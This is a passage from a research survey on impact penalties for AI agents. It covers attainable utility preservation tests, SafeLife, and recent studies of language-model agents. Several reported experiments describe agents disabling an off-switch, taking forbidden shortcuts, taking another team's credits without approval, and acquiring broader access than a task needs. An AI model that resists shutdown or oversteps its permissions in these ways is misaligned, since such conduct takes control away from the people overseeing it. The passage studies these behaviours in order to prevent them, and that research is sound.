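### Five tests of attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues tested the missing combination on five levels. The agent earns 1 point for completing its task in each level. A hidden score deducts 2 points if, depending on the level, the agent wedges a crate in a corner, bumps into a person pacing across its path, disables an off-switch, puts a rescued vase back on a belt, or stops a pallet that is moving towards a person waiting for it.

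The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. One penalized agent learned everything by trial and error. The others were planners that looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level. The attainable utility planners took their estimates of the auxiliary values from the learning agent.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
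| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Absolute penalty, stepwise inaction | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Losses only, stepwise inaction | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Absolute penalty, inaction from the start | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Absolute penalty, starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
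| Absolute penalty, learned by trial and error | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |

The losses-only agent fails only the off-switch test, because disabling the switch raises its attainable values and its penalty ignores increases.

The trial-and-error agent fails the same test because it compares each action with only one step of waiting, after which it could still disable the switch. The planners compare the outcomes nine steps later, when an agent that disabled the switch is still running and one that waited is off. For an auxiliary goal that gives 1 point per step, that difference is 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points.

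The version of relative reachability tested here failed two of the five tests, each for a different reason. Its baseline was inaction from the start, which led to offsetting, and it counted only losses, which left the off-switch unprotected. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used stepwise inaction and absolute changes. The table is therefore evidence for these two features, not for choosing attainable utility over reachability.

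The penalty also applies to finishing the task. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty is λ. At λ = 0.67 the trial-and-error agent keeps 0.33 points for finishing, but above λ = 1 it never goes to the goal.

### From an off-switch to a stock of credits

These results support penalizing gains, since staying switched on increases what an agent can do. The evidence comes from one small level that both groups used. But the finding holds for two measures and two baselines, and the reason for it is simple, so it probably does not depend on the details of the level.

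Drawing conclusions about resources is harder because no level contains anything that an agent can acquire, use up and return. The vase comes closest to a loan, but the agent fails that test by putting the vase back, whereas a designer wants an agent to return what it borrows. The absolute penalty with stepwise inaction passes all five of Turner's tests, but those tests could not have revealed that it penalizes BORROW almost twice as heavily as HOARD on the computing cluster.

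The levels suggest a weakness in penalizing gains alone. Wedging the crate in a corner mainly reduces the agent's options, so a gains-only penalty with the same random goals would probably let it take the short route.

Turner's 2020 formula penalizes only gains and uses the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. He tested it in the off-switch level, where the agent disabled the switch only if λ was 0.125 or lower. The trial-and-error agent with the original formula disabled the switch at any λ up to 1.

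The two thresholds can't be compared directly because the formulas divide the penalty by different scales. Under the original formula, almost all of the penalty comes from finishing the level. Above λ = 1, the agent leaves the switch alone because the goal is no longer worth reaching.

Under the gains-only formula, finishing incurs no penalty, but the agent loses points on its way to the goal. Each step on the best route that isn't immediately rewarded incurs a penalty of λ/γ, or roughly λ. Disabling the switch is one of those steps, so it incurs the same penalty as walking one square closer. At λ = 0.125, eight such steps would cancel out the 1 point that the goal is worth. An agent with λ = 0.2 might therefore stand still in a level of the same length with no off-switch. The check shows that the formula can make an agent accept shutdown, but not that it penalizes resistance to shutdown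 specifically.

### SafeLife

Experiments in gridworlds with a few dozen states don't show whether these penalties work at a larger scale. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test and said that impact penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife.

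SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves through the grid and creates or destroys cells. The green patterns do not affect its reward, and the side-effect score measures how much their final state differs from what it would have been without the agent.

The agent cannot keep a table of values for billions of states, so it uses neural networks. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli needed an auxiliary goal that a network could learn. They recorded 100,000 steps of random exploration and trained a network to compress each view of the world into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain, and then trained on the penalized task reward.

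| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | higher |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

When the task was to remove red cells, an agent with a simpler penalty on any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than one using attainable utility preservation, but it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the simpler penalty usually earned no reward.

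This is good evidence that an absolute penalty can work outside toy problems, though it has limits. Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more levels. Four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than one, the reverse of the gridworld finding, and the researchers could not explain why.

The study tested only penalties on absolute changes, so it does not help a designer choose between penalizing gains and penalizing losses. The authors suspect that destroying a pattern lowers attainable value for many goals at once. If so, a losses-only penalty might have worked as well. The tasks also included no supply that the agent could hoard or use up.

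### Language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies an absolute penalty inspired by attainable utility preservation to language-model agents, but it measures security flaws and ethical violations, not resources. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that penalizes acquisition and consumption separately in such agents. Work on consumption includes the token and tool-call penalties described earlier and *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), which analyses what resources agents need. Other studies examine whether agents take more than they should.

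In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), seven language models administered a simulated Linux computer. Across 2,800 tasks, another model judged whether they had done anything beyond what the task required. The rate of resource acquisition, which covers hoarding, unnecessary data collection and exploring the network, averaged 0.87% and was highest for GPT-5 mini, at 3.7%.

Azarm and colleagues set out to measure the gap between what an agent acquires and what it needs. However, they report rates rather than amounts, so their results do not show how much an agent took or whether it used or returned it. The rates may also be too low, because they tuned the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where that was standard practice.

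In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models office tasks with an official procedure and a shortcut, which was against the rules in most versions. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, shortcut use rose from 4 of 210 runs to 37 of 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

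One task comes close to a choice between consuming less and acquiring more. A cloud service is about to exceed its budget, and the agent can scale the service down, ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. When the official route was blocked, the model GLM-5.1 scaled the service down as far as was safe, was still 500 credits short, and took 500 from the other team. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

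If the service then used up those credits, the ledger would resemble BURN's, and a net charge would not capture the transfer. But the agent took only what it lacked, so the example does not show whether it would keep a surplus.

The researchers also tried simple remedies on the Gemini models, using the three tasks with the most violations. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 with either of two changes: repeating the policy in the prompt, or giving the agent an approved way to report the obstacle. The sample is small, but it suggests that designers should give agents a way to report obstacles before relying on a penalty.

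Two other benchmarks cover related problems. *FORTIS* (2026) tests whether agents choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. It reports that models from different families often take broader access than they need, for example by using one tool that reaches many resources instead of using a narrower tool several times. *PropensityBench* (2025) puts agents under pressure in several ways, such as cutting their remaining processing power from nearly 100% to less than 1%. Scarcity is a condition of that test, whereas a study of the two penalties would have to measure what the agents then acquired and consumed.

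*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) offers a possible substitute for attainable utility. It estimates empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future surroundings, from records of the agent's behaviour, without specifying any goals. But Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an agent's empowerment can stay the same when it loses access to one state and gains access to another. A penalty based on empowerment might therefore not apply to an agent that destroyed the sushi on the belt and replaced it with a vase.

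### The best policy and the trained agent

Most of the mathematics behind these penalties describes the best policy for a penalized reward. Turner's 2019 planners came close to following such a policy because they calculated the consequences of each action before choosing one. If a formula doesn't penalize hoarding, a planner will hoard whenever that helps with its task.

During training, a language model tries actions, and the rewards determine which of them become more likely. Once trained, it does not normally choose its actions by calculating the reward formula. This is consistent with Turner's later view that rewards adjust a model rather than serve as its goals.

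For this reason, a penalty affects training only through what the agent tries. Suppose an agent hoards credits in one of every 1,000 attempts, and each training update compares eight attempts. Only about one update in 125 will include any hoarding. Raising λ tenfold may completely change the best policy, but it has no effect on the other 124 updates. If the agent does learn from the penalty, it may learn only to avoid drawing on that pool, and still collect passwords or storage.

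In one SafeLife task, the agent trained with a penalty earned 11% more task reward than the agent trained without one. The agent without a penalty was maximizing task reward alone, so it cannot have found its best policy. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suspect that the penalty happened to work as a shaping reward and helped the agent learn.

The researchers raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty too early may settle on doing nothing. The best policy for the final reward depends only on the final λ, but the policy the agent learns may also depend on earlier values. Even on the small vase level, the agent trained with the losses-only version of attainable utility sometimes avoided offsetting when it should not have, probably because learning had not converged.

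Analysing the best policy still helps find loopholes, because an incentive to hoard can influence training whenever the agent happens to try hoarding. The experiments on tool calls show that a penalty can change trained behaviour in the intended direction, although the penalty in one experiment made a model almost stop using tools. To find out whether a penalty on consumption leads to hoarding, researchers would have to train agents with access to spare resources and record what the agents acquire, use, return and still hold at the end.
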